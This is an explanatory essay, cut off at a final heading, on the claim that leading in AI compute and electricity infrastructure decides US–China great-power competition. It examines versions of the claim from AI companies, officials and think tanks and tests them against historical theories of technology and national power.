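# The argument that leadership in AI and energy infrastructure decides great-power competition

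## What the argument claims and who makes it

Since 2024 a number of technology companies, politicians and policy researchers, most of them American, have argued that the country that leads in artificial intelligence will lead the 21st century, and that data centres and power plants will determine which country that is. They nearly always compare the United States with China, and they conclude that democracies must build faster than authoritarian states because the leading side will set the rules for a technology useful to both secret police and hospitals.

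People who worked at AI companies wrote the first versions of the argument. It later appeared in corporate policy proposals, a federal strategy, Senate speeches and a think tank's financial model. Its proponents agree on the conclusion far more than on the reasons for it. Some think the United States is short of electricity, while others think China is short of chips. They also mean at least three different things by "winning".

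### Chips, data centres and gigawatts

An AI data centre is a large building, or a campus of them, that houses racks of specialised chips and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips. Unlike a laptop's main processor, they carry out many thousands of simple multiplications at once, and such multiplications make up most of a language model's computation. "Compute" is the usual word for the chips' processing capacity.

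To train a model, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts the next word, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Computer chips repeat this over trillions of words, for weeks or months. Answering one request with the finished model takes far less computation than training it, but every word requires another pass through the network, so the total grows with the number of users. Each calculation uses a tiny amount of electricity and turns it into heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity.

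Developers want more compute because adding it has so far improved models at a fairly predictable rate. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports them.

People in this debate often measure power in gigawatts, or billions of watts. Power is the rate at which energy is used or delivered. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) equate one gigawatt with the output of a typical nuclear plant and estimate that a five-gigawatt cluster would use more power than London does on average. A plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver at once, while its generation is the energy it delivers over time, measured in gigawatt-hours. A one-gigawatt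 nuclear plant running nonstop at full capacity would generate 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year. A solar farm of the same capacity generates much less, because it produces no power at night. Comparisons between countries can differ greatly depending on whether they use capacity or generation.

By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is about two kilowatts per chip, roughly the draw of an electric kettle running continuously. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects the largest clusters of 2030 to need closer to a million chips and five gigawatts. Anthropic has forecast that the American AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, about 4 per cent of the US grid's current generating capacity.

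Developers care about how soon they can get power as well as how much is available. The industry calls the time from a project's approval to its first running chips the "time to power". *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis. xAI faced a long wait for a grid connection, so it rented gas generators small enough to travel by road and accepted a much higher cost per unit of electricity. Power that a company generates at the data centre, as xAI did, is called on-site or behind-the-meter power.

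### The five claims

The argument runs as a chain:

1. AI will be a main source of economic and military power.
2. AI capability depends on compute.
3. Compute depends on electricity and speed of construction.
4. So the country that builds the most will lead.
5. If that country is authoritarian, surveillance and repression will spread.

The claim that the biggest builder will lead follows from the earlier ones only if electricity and construction are the scarcest inputs. A country with idle power stations and no advanced chips gains nothing from another power station. The inference also requires that a country control the data centres on its soil, even when foreign companies own them. It further requires that compute turn into national strength fairly quickly, without a long delay for what economists call diffusion, the process in which firms and armies learn to use a new technology.

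The claim about repression is the argument's reason why people in Nairobi or Lisbon should care whether the largest computing clusters are in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Someone could accept all the earlier claims and still not mind who leads.

### The first versions, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most dramatic version of the argument in his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human expert, will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost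 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because billions of automated researchers would do decades of weapons development in that time. He adds that better sensors might even find a rival's nuclear submarines, which would undo nuclear deterrence.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what a technological gap of decades does to an army, but not that AI can open such a gap in three years. For that claim, Aschenbrenner relies on his forecast that AI will automate research.

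Aschenbrenner writes that the binding constraint on the largest training clusters will be industrial mobilisation and above all power, on the order of 100 gigawatts for a trillion-dollar cluster. He thinks chips matter less, because China can already make usable ones on an older manufacturing process at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. China also added roughly as much generating capacity over a decade as the United States has in total. But he does not think construction settles the contest, because he credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress. He expects the American advantage in algorithms to be worth as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, unless China steals them. So he most urgently asks for security at the AI laboratories. He also wants the clusters built on American soil and the companies working with the military.

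Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety reasons. He argues that a two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months to check that it controls its AI systems, which a two-month lead would not allow. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later compared the essay's date-specific forecasts with events and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics. Aschenbrenner had expected security to tighten, but Washington loosened its export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries.

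A month after Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the argument to a general readership in a *Washington Post* op-ed. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024), published in *Fortune*, reports that Altman described a choice between an AI that the United States and its allies spread around the world and an authoritarian one that entrenches its owners' power. He added that "there is no third option". He called for stronger security, much more infrastructure (from data centres to power plants), a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms.

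The op-ed's argument depends mostly on the two-way choice, which Altman asserts without much defence. He leaves out the possibilities that several countries hold comparable systems or that the rivals reach an agreement. Aschenbrenner does consider a treaty, but he rejects it, arguing that a country that cheated could pull ahead in months, so no one would dare to keep the agreement.

In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, quickly expand its own capacity and block its adversaries' access to chips, then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. The physicist Max Tegmark criticizes the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, where he says he considers it harmful to American security whatever one's geopolitical preferences. He reports that the RAND Corporation also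 calls it an entente, while others privately prefer "crush China". The magazine Current Affairs objects to the simpler view that good democracies must stop bad autocracies.

In November 2024 OpenAI turned the argument into a legislative programme. "Infrastructure is destiny", OpenAI (2024) wrote in its *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US*, and "energy above all" would decide whether the country kept its lead. The company made five proposals:

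- economic zones in which states and the federal government speed up permits for AI infrastructure
- a National Transmission Highway Act to pay for power lines, fibre and gas pipelines
- government commitments to buy energy, so that private investors face less risk
- a compact with neighbouring countries, later extending to allies and to Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE)
- use of the US Navy's experience with about 100 small reactors to revive civilian nuclear power

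The blueprint repeats Altman's phrase that there is no third option, but applies it to investment rather than to the op-ed's choice between two kinds of political order. It claims that an estimated $175 billion in investment funds will flow to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects.

### Officials take it up, 2025

Joe Biden's White House had already accepted the premises. In the ChinaTalk interview *Energy: How to Build Compute in America*, the official who led the White House's work on AI infrastructure explained the executive order of January 2025. He reasoned that if current training methods continue, frontier developers need sites of a gigawatt or more, and the United States needs such sites to stay ahead. Many later speakers dropped the condition about training methods.

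Under Donald Trump, the argument became a case for particular fuels. Doug Burgum, his pick for interior secretary, told senators at his January 2025 confirmation hearing that the country would lose the AI arms race to China without more baseload power, which comes from plants that run continuously (Brown, McDermott and Dura, 2025, *Trump's interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more ...*). In September he told reporters that losing this race was a greater existential threat than a degree of warming.

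The administration had meanwhile halted work on nearly complete offshore wind farms, which energy researchers saw as a contradiction. Schonhardt and Hiar (2025), in *Burgum: Losing AI race is more dangerous than climate change*, quote Jesse Jenkins of Princeton, who called the obstruction of clean energy the biggest threat to American influence over AI. Wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 per cent of new American capacity in 2024, and buyers of gas turbines faced years-long waits. Burgum had argued at the hearing that the grid already has too much intermittent power. Intermittency is a problem for a data centre that runs all night. But Burgum's own argument requires that the speed of construction decide the contest, so it is hard to see how halting nearly complete wind farms helps the United States.

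Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming made the energy version of the argument in a Senate floor speech in late July 2025. He called AI an arms race in which "energy is the ammunition" and said Wyoming's coal, gas and minerals would supply it. Of the five claims, he relied almost entirely on the one linking electricity to leadership. He barely mentioned chips, where the American position is strongest.

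The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) the same month, under the heading "Winning the Race". It opens with a quotation from Trump that sets the aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten, counts more than 90 federal actions in three groups: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The actions include speeding up the construction of data centres and selling allies "full-stack" export packages that combine American chips, models, software and standards.

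One passage is hard to reconcile with the idea that the biggest builder leads. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the section on innovation describes the bottleneck as slow adoption by large established organisations, for example in health care, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. If this is right, a country could build the most data centres and still fall behind one that had fewer but used them better.

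The fullest company version is OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which appeared in September. OpenAI opens with a count: China added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, a third of everything the United States has. The company calls the difference an "Electron Gap". The figure refers to capacity and not to generation, and it covers power for every purpose, of which AI is a small part. OpenAI's list of requests had grown since the previous autumn:

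- faster environmental review, through a bill called the SPEED Act
- federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy chips made in the United States
- use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government put some customers' orders ahead of others', for turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment
- federal loans for new energy technologies, with priority for projects linked to AI
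- "strategic infrastructure alliances" with like-minded countries through its own programme, OpenAI for Countries

CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* recommends that the United States use gas, solar and storage in the short term and seek "global electricity supply dominance" through nuclear power in the long term.

### Chips, coalitions and the versions of 2026

By the spring of 2026, two of the most developed versions of the argument had moved the emphasis away from electricity, at least where China is concerned. Anthropic's *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* (2026), published in May, acknowledges that China has talented researchers, plenty of data and "abundant and cheap energy", but argues that its laboratories lack chips. It says they stay close to the frontier by obtaining smuggled American chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by distillation,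 which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Anthropic then describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes those routes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the routes stay open, Chinese models trail by a few months, and Beijing puts them to use faster. The company therefore asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and promotion of American AI abroad, but not for more power plants.

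Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing in June, agree that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. They take the opposite view of the United States and its allies, where they see connecting to the grid as the usual obstacle. In their financial model, a year's delay there costs more than a doubling of electricity prices. Together, the two papers support a more careful claim, that compute depends on electricity in countries that can buy chips freely. A country under export controls runs out of chips first, so its surplus electricity helps it little. This seriously weakens OpenAI's presentation, which infers China's ability to deploy AI from the growth of its grid. The objection would no longer apply if Chinese factories learned to make good chips in quantity, as Aschenbrenner expected them to within a few years.

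The Carnegie authors also define "building most" differently. They argue that no single democracy can host all the world's AI infrastructure, so they count the total built by a coalition, which could combine American capital and chips with Canadian hydropower, Australian sunshine and the cold Nordic climate. They want to shift relative progress and say explicitly that they are not calling for a faster build-out overall. They also disagree with OpenAI about the means. They want governments to shorten waits for permits and grid connections but keep public money out of a lucrative industry, and they warn that using the Defense Production Act might not work as intended.

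The versions therefore rest on different parts of the chain, and a reader who rejects one claim need not reject them all.

| Version | What it cannot do without | What it could give up |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AI as a decisive military advantage; permanent dictatorship if the wrong side wins | The idea that the biggest builder leads, since stolen algorithms could outweigh it |
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | Electricity and construction as the limit on compute | The military claim, since jobs and growth support the same requests |
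| Barrasso and Burgum | Electricity as the limit on compute | For Burgum, the claim about repression |
| White House plan | AI as a source of national power | The claim about repression, since dominance is its own goal |
| Anthropic and Amodei | Compute as the main input; repression if China leads | Electricity as the limit on China |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | All five, with a group of countries in place of one | The need for any single country to build the most |

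### Three ideas of winning

Much of the disagreement about policy comes from an unstated disagreement about what victory would look like.

For Aschenbrenner and Amodei, winning means being first to reach transformative AI, meaning systems that change economies and warfare as deeply as industrialisation did. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If such a country had 100 million inhabitants, he suggests, 10 million could work on military strategy, 10 million on drones and 10 million on intelligence, with others left for further tasks. A nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. On this view, the contest depends on how many months one side's best systems are ahead of the other's. Every advanced chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory narrows that lead, and hardly any price could justify the sale. Amodei wants members of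 his coalition to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. He also supports pending American bills that would tighten export controls.

People who hold this view disagree about whether anyone can win for good. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might settle matters. Anthropic warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line that does not exist, and describes a continuing contest over the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. If Anthropic's description is closer to the truth, a lead has to be maintained every year, and rushing once to get ahead makes less sense.

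Other proponents judge leadership by market share, or how much of the world runs on a country's technology. In the White House's announcement of the Action Plan (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology". A country whose ministries, banks and hospitals depend on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch, and the supplier would gain influence as well as revenue. This is the reasoning behind export packages and OpenAI for Countries.

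One case for selling chips to China is that Chinese developers would go on writing software for American hardware, the revenue would pay for the next generation of chips, and Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would lose customers in its own market. Amodei thinks this treats AI as an ordinary trade issue, like telecommunications, when it should be treated like nuclear weapons. Anthropic also argues that the sales could fail even if market share were all that mattered. In its pessimistic scenario, China meets demand at home with American chips, some of them sold under licence, and exports its own older chips to poorer countries, where they win customers because they are cheap and good enough. The company also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud provider who dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

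The dispute depends on whether Huawei can sell every chip it makes. If it can, American sales displace nothing and add to China's compute. If it cannot, American competition could deprive Huawei of the revenue it needs to improve. Anthropic's evidence of scarcity in China suggests that, for now, Huawei can sell all it makes.

The Carnegie paper argues for a third idea, keeping most of the world's compute inside a group of democracies. It focuses on where data centres are located because a government can tax a data centre on its soil, inspect it, require safety tests of the models that run there, and in a crisis keep it running or shut it off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a large host to an oil exporter in OPEC, and think even a single-digit share of world supply would give leverage. They concede that the host does not automatically control what a foreign owner trains there, and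 that a local copy of a model soon falls behind without updates from its developer. On chips, they favour an export system that gives better access to members of the coalition, which would not include China. The system would resemble the Biden administration's tiered rule, but they would prefer to negotiate it with allies.

The Gulf monarchies show the differences between the three ideas even more clearly than China does, because everyone agrees that they have money, energy and few obstacles to construction. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* lists the Middle East and China among the places that could take the build-out away from the United States. Aschenbrenner wants no clusters in "dictatorships that offer easy money", since a host could seize the hardware or the models. For someone who wants the world to run on American technology, a Gulf state that buys a hundred thousand Nvidia chips is a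 success. Carnegie's paper accepts some building in the Gulf but not much reliance on it. It mentions the Gulf states' ties to Beijing, their interest in AI for surveillance, and the Iranian strikes of March 2026 on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. OpenAI suggested the UAE as a partner in 2024, in the same document that promised an AI "shaped by democratic values", but did not explain what further criterion would admit an absolute monarchy to a coalition against authoritarian AI.

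### What the contrast with surveillance states is for

Nearly every version of the argument contrasts free societies with surveillance states. The role of this contrast varies from text to text, and a reader can identify it by removing the contrast and seeing what remains of the argument.

Aschenbrenner predicts that a dictator with advanced AI might hold power indefinitely. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders or stage coups. Robotic forces could do neither, and AI could examine each citizen for signs of dissent. Anthropic likewise argues that AI could end repression's dependence on human enforcers, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that economic growth used to require skilled workers, who tended to ask for political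 rights, and that automation may remove the need for them. They also predict more accidents under authoritarian rule, because officials who fear bad news hide it, as they did at Chernobyl. Evidence on surveillance and regime survival can support or undermine these claims.

Barrasso uses the contrast as a moral reason to build. He told the Senate that China's AI policy rests on oppression and America's on "freedom, privacy, and innovation". He doesn't predict how Chinese surveillance would spread, and his case for Wyoming's coal and gas would be the same without the passage. Altman's op-ed falls between Barrasso and Aschenbrenner. It is mainly an appeal to choose a side, but it also makes predictions, such as that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would force foreign companies to hand over user data.

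In his reported statements, Burgum does not contrast democracies with autocracies. When he mentioned autocracies at his hearing, he meant Russia, Iran and Venezuela, and he complained that they produce oil and gas with weaker environmental safeguards. The Action Plan makes only slight, practical use of the contrast. It calls for a federal centre to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions.

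In its papers, OpenAI uses the contrast between free and authoritarian societies to support its requests. It describes free societies as places where infrastructure is built because people want it, and authoritarian ones as places where the party orders it and the result serves "control, conformity, and surveillance". It then argues that democracies must build as fast as authoritarian states, and on that basis asks for permits, loan guarantees and use of the Defense Production Act. OpenAI predicts that Chinese exports will lock poorer countries into surveillance systems, and offering those countries an alternative is a sensible response to that danger. The danger supports a loan guarantee for American chip purchases much less directly, since the guarantee would lower the company's costs whether or not surveillance spread. OpenAI is also somewhat inconsistent in praising markets over state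 command while asking the state to move AI companies to the front of the queue for transformers. Companies, like senators from coal states, have interests in what they recommend. That alone does not make a recommendation wrong, but it means that each request needs its own justification, which the comparison with China cannot provide.

Amodei argues that if AI lets one government repress its citizens without their cooperation, it lets any government do so, a conclusion most of the others avoid. His June 2026 essay therefore proposes limits on the American state as well: a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic use, an end to the purchase of bulk personal data from brokers, and a right for people facing government action to AI as capable as the government's own. He would make such safeguards a condition of membership in the coalition. Aschenbrenner also doubts that anyone with such power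 would find it easy to resist using it, but he puts his trust in the American constitutional tradition. By Amodei's argument, a democracy that built the most data centres but adopted none of the safeguards would not have dealt with the danger that justified building them.

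## Theories of technology and national power, tested on history

For decades, political scientists have studied how technology helps great powers rise. Two of their theories bear directly on the claim that the country that builds the most AI and energy infrastructure will lead. According to one, a country rises by dominating the most important new industry of its time. According to the other, it rises by putting a new technology to use across its whole economy, whoever invented it.

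### Leading industries and wide adoption

In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), Modelski and Thompson argue that surges of economic innovation, linked to major wars, determine which state leads the world. A leading sector is an industry that grows out of a radical innovation, expands much faster than the rest of the economy and changes how older industries work. Examples include cotton spinning in the 18th century and car-making in the 20th.

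Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, argues that one country pioneers a new industry and for a time earns monopoly profits from it. Its rise unsettles the other leading states, and a long war follows. The profits help the pioneer pay for a navy and hold together a winning coalition. It comes out of the war stronger, while its allies and enemies are exhausted, and a second surge of innovation extends its lead before the others catch up. Thompson reports statistical work in which growth in the leader's new industries raised growth at home and abroad, but growth abroad slowed the leader's growth, so a lead begins to erode almost as soon as a country gains it.

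The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner of Tufts University, who describes the route to dominance as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A country that merely housed another country's chips would not qualify, because the innovation would have happened elsewhere.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this account in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which raise productivity across most of an economy once most industries have adopted them. Because the gains come from use, he expects the winner to be the country with the broadest base of people who can apply the technology to ordinary work. He calls the schools and systems that train these people "skill infrastructure". Four reviews of the book, with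 Ding's response, appear in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

The two theories give different advice to anyone trying to judge a country's prospects from its data centres.

| | Leading industries | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| What a country must do | Pioneer the new industry and hold most of it | Spread the technology through most of its economy |
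| What to measure | Its share of the best models, chips and cloud services | Use of AI by ordinary firms, and the number of engineers who can adapt it |
| When power follows | While rivals are still catching up | After a long period of adoption, often decades |
| What having the most data centres would bring | A temporary lead, if its own firms also make the innovations | Little, unless the rest of the economy uses them |

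Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China in AI, despite China's research spending and its many patents and publications, because computing skills are more widespread in the American economy. He complains that officials in Washington worry about inventions leaking to China when they should be increasing the supply of engineers, partly by continuing to admit Chinese students.

Thompson has also added energy to the older theory, making it the closest academic theory to the argument for power plants. Britain led the world's switch to coal, and by the start of the Second World War the United States controlled about half of the known oil. Thompson infers that the next leading economy will probably pioneer whatever replaces coal and oil. Thompson and Zakhirova (2018), in *Racing to the top*, add that a new energy source helps a leader by making new inventions cheap to run. In Concordia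 College's *Zakhirova Releases Book on Energy and Political Power*, they say that American leadership now depends on the race for renewable energy. Their theory therefore supports building a new kind of energy system and gives much less support to building more of an old one, such as Wyoming's coal plants. Thompson allows that the link between new fuels and new leaders may hold only for the age of coal and oil.

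### Britain, coal and steam

The dates of Britain's rise fit poorly with the theory that energy and machines make great powers, even though Britain looks like the easiest case for it. Britain had coal and James Watt's engine, and it led the world economy for most of the 19th century.

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured how much steam added to British productivity between 1760 and 1910. Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. For steam the sum has two parts:

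contribution of steam = (steam capital's share of national income × growth in steam capital per worker) + (saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP per year)

In Britain, the annual cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, in constant prices. The country had 9.659 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the annual saving was about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is only about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

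The effect was smaller still during the industrial revolution. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam drew level with water as a power source only in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital. The early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and textile mills could not run high-pressure engines economically until boilers improved in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any. Steam contributed most in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, about 80 years after Watt's patent, when Britain had long been the leading economy.

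Britain had far more steam engines than any other country in 1800, so counting them would have correctly identified the leading power. But the engines were not yet the reason for Britain's lead. Thompson's account fits this, since he dates the first industrial surge to cotton and iron between 1763 and 1792, and the major inventions in cotton spinning were originally designed for other sources of power. Ding's account fits too, because he credits the spread of machinery and factories in general, helped by mechanics' institutes that gave evening lectures to working engineers. The case counts against the simpler view that a country owes its position to having the most of the new power source.

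Crafts's comparison with computers suggests that AI could raise productivity sooner than Ding expects. Electricity gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, half the delay of steam. Computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam and railways together ever added in Britain, although some of the difference comes from a more generous way of measuring prices. If delays are shrinking with each technology, which three technologies are too few to establish, AI might raise productivity within years, and an early lead in infrastructure would matter more than it did for steam.

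### The United States and Germany

By 1900 Germany had the world's best chemists and its leading chemical industry. Writers who favour the leading-industry theory have often treated Germany as the model of a rising power. The United States overtook Britain instead, and Ding argues that it did so because Americans spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, along with basic chemical processes that German firms had often pioneered.

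This is probably Ding's best case, because the country with the more brilliant inventors did not end up with the higher productivity. But electricity doesn't explain the American rise well. Forty years after the first power stations was the 1920s, and American industry had pulled ahead of Britain's before then. Ding's argument depends on machine tools instead.

Thompson could also deny that his theory identified Germany as the leader. His list of leading economies has the United States leading in steel, chemicals and electronics from 1850 to 1914. Whether Germany "led" therefore depends on whether one counts discoveries in one branch of industry or output across several. AI presents the same problem. A country could lead in models, chips, electricity or robots, and a theorist who chooses among them after the fact can make almost any outcome fit the theory.

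Thompson's explanation of Britain's decline suggests that countries that build on a large scale can be left with the wrong equipment when energy sources change. Britain's earlier success had left it heavily invested in coal. It had little oil at home and was slow to switch to electricity.

### Soviet electricity and steel

Lenin described communism as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, and in 1920 his government set up a commission to plan that electrification. Few states have tried as hard to become powerful by building power stations and heavy industry. According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000), electricity output rose from 43 billion kilowatt-hours in 1945 to 78 billion in 1949, well above its pre-war level, and steel output nearly doubled in the same four years.

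The Soviet Union did this partly by copying. According to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*, American engineers and managers helped reproduce the steel mills of Gary, Indiana, Ford's River Rouge plant, and a large Alabama dam with its generators. The Soviet Union acquired these designs and methods fairly easily, and they made it a formidable military power but not the leading economy. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet economy would soon overtake that of the United States, but by 1963 its output was growing at only 2.5 per cent a year, according to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*.

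Soviet steel production passed America's in the 1970s. By then steel no longer marked the technological frontier, so the case is consistent with the leading-industry theory. It also fits Ding's theory, because Soviet planners were much better at raising output than at getting new methods into ordinary use. But it contradicts the assumption that quantities of energy and metal measure power. CINC, a standard index of national capability, relies on that assumption, since two of its six components are energy consumption and iron and steel production. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* concludes that CINC either overrates the Soviet Union and China or underrates the United States. Tellis, Bially and colleagues, writing at RAND for the US Army, point out that some aggregate indicators had ranked the Soviet Union as a significant power before it collapsed.

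Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, proposes measuring a country's power by its resources minus what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Beckley finds that these net measures predict the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over two centuries better than gross measures. A grid's total capacity in gigawatts is a gross measure, because it includes the power used to heat homes and run smelters as well as any available for AI.

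The Soviet Union never generated as much electricity as the United States, so its history is not evidence of what happens to a country that leads the world in electricity. China now generates nearly two and a half times as much as the United States, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It also has private firms, export markets and a large consumer economy that the Soviet Union lacked.

### Japan in the 1980s

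In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz (2024) recalls the American policy establishment's fear in the 1980s that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power. It did not, and Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and further through the American economy, including its services, and produced the productivity boom of the 1990s. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen consider the case strong evidence for Ding's theory, because the older theory appeared to predict a change of leader that never came.

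David Kang, another of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people. He puts its population at about a third of America's in the 1990s, so each Japanese worker would have had to produce three times as much as an American to match American output. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match its output with a quarter of the output per person. Kang also blames Japan's governments, which he says avoided necessary reforms, for economic growth of less than 1 per cent a year from 1990 to 2019.

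Ding answers that Japan's population was about half of America's, which is right for 1990, and that its challenge was real. By his figures, Japanese output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and total output at 71 per cent, whereas China's total is now about 65 per cent. But half as many people, each producing 85 per cent as much, would make only a little over 40 per cent of American output, so Ding's two figures for Japan cannot rest on the same exchange rate. On the measure he uses for output per person, Japan's total was never very close to America's, and Kang's point about size largely holds.

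It is also unclear whether the older theory ever predicted a Japanese victory. Thompson lists information industries as the leading sector from 1973 and assigns them, with a question mark, to the United States, but he was writing in 2012, when the answer was easier to see. Either way, the case shows that a country can lead the world in the electronics people worry about and still fail to overtake the country that uses computers best.

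### How much the cases can show

The cases of Soviet steel and Japanese electronics refute the claim that leadership in a prominent industry guarantees overall leadership, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. Both cases are consistent with the weaker claim that a country far behind in compute will struggle to lead.

It is much harder to use these cases to show what does cause a rise. In Thompson's account, every leading economy from Portugal onwards went through about a generation of global war between two surges of innovation. The United States in 1945 had the newest industries, but it also had undamaged factories while its competitors' cities were in ruins, and we cannot observe how it would have done with only one of these advantages. Modelski and Thompson extend their series back to 10th-century China to get more cases, but this means comparing information technology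 with Portuguese trade in gold and pepper. Thompson himself says that most scholars of world politics do not accept his assumptions. Ding adds a statistical study of computer use across a larger group of countries. It helps show that skills spread technology, but it is weaker evidence on whether the spread of technology changes which country leads.

Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until it has spread. Wei and Solingen similarly want Ding to define skill infrastructure in advance instead of inferring it from success. Ding replies that researchers can estimate how general a technology is from the variety of patents that mention it. He concedes that he has not specified which institutions work, and notes that evening lectures taught the needed skills in one century and computer science degrees in another. The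 patent method resolves Drezner's objection fairly well for AI, whose range of uses few people now doubt. The concession is more serious, because comparing American and Chinese skills today requires knowing which skills to count.

Ding's admirers sometimes claim more for his work than he does. In a podcast interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said he had asked how technology, if it was the driving force, helped Britain lead. He had not tried to explain why Britain became a great power.

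### Railways, power grids and broadband

Proponents often compare data centres with earlier networks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that AI is making compute strategically important, as railways did for steel and coal, and engines did for oil. Such comparisons are good evidence that infrastructure can change an economy, but the way the gains were distributed fits the proponents' argument less well.

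Private companies built Britain's railways, after Parliament approved each line. Crafts reports that by 1855 the capital in them equalled 30 per cent of GDP. Many investors in the boom of the 1840s lost money, while shippers and passengers gained from cheaper transport. The gain was appreciable but did not transform British growth, because the railways' annual output was still small relative to GDP. The railways also did little to change where industry was located, since canals had already made Manchester and Birmingham large industrial towns. British engineers then used British capital to build lines on other continents, which paid dividends to London, though the track itself was abroad. The United States had roughly three times Britain's mileage by 1860 and later overtook Britain. That gives some support to the idea that the biggest builder leads, although the country's size explains much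 of both its mileage and its rise.

Private utilities built most of the early American power grid in the cities. They saw little profit in wiring farms, so from the 1930s the federal government lent money to rural cooperatives to do it. Manufacturers gained most from electricity once they redesigned their factories, which was the slow part of the change. Steam-powered mills had arranged their machines around a central shaft, but electric motors let managers put each machine where the work required it.

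Broadband fits the argument worst, because leadership in networks did not determine which country led in the services that ran over them. In the late 1990s American telecommunications companies laid much more fibre than their customers could use, and several went bankrupt. Internet companies and households later used the cables cheaply. South Korea had the highest rate of broadband subscription among rich countries in the early 2000s, yet American firms built most of the largest international internet businesses.

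Data centres also lose their usefulness faster than earlier infrastructure did. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put computing equipment at about 80 per cent of the capital cost, and companies replace it every three to six years. Bankrupt fibre companies left cables that worked for decades, whereas a bankrupt data centre company would leave a building, a valuable grid connection and ageing chips. A country that builds too much AI infrastructure can therefore expect to be left with less of lasting use than earlier builders were, and a country that wants to stay ahead has to keep paying for new equipment.

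### The case for a lasting lead

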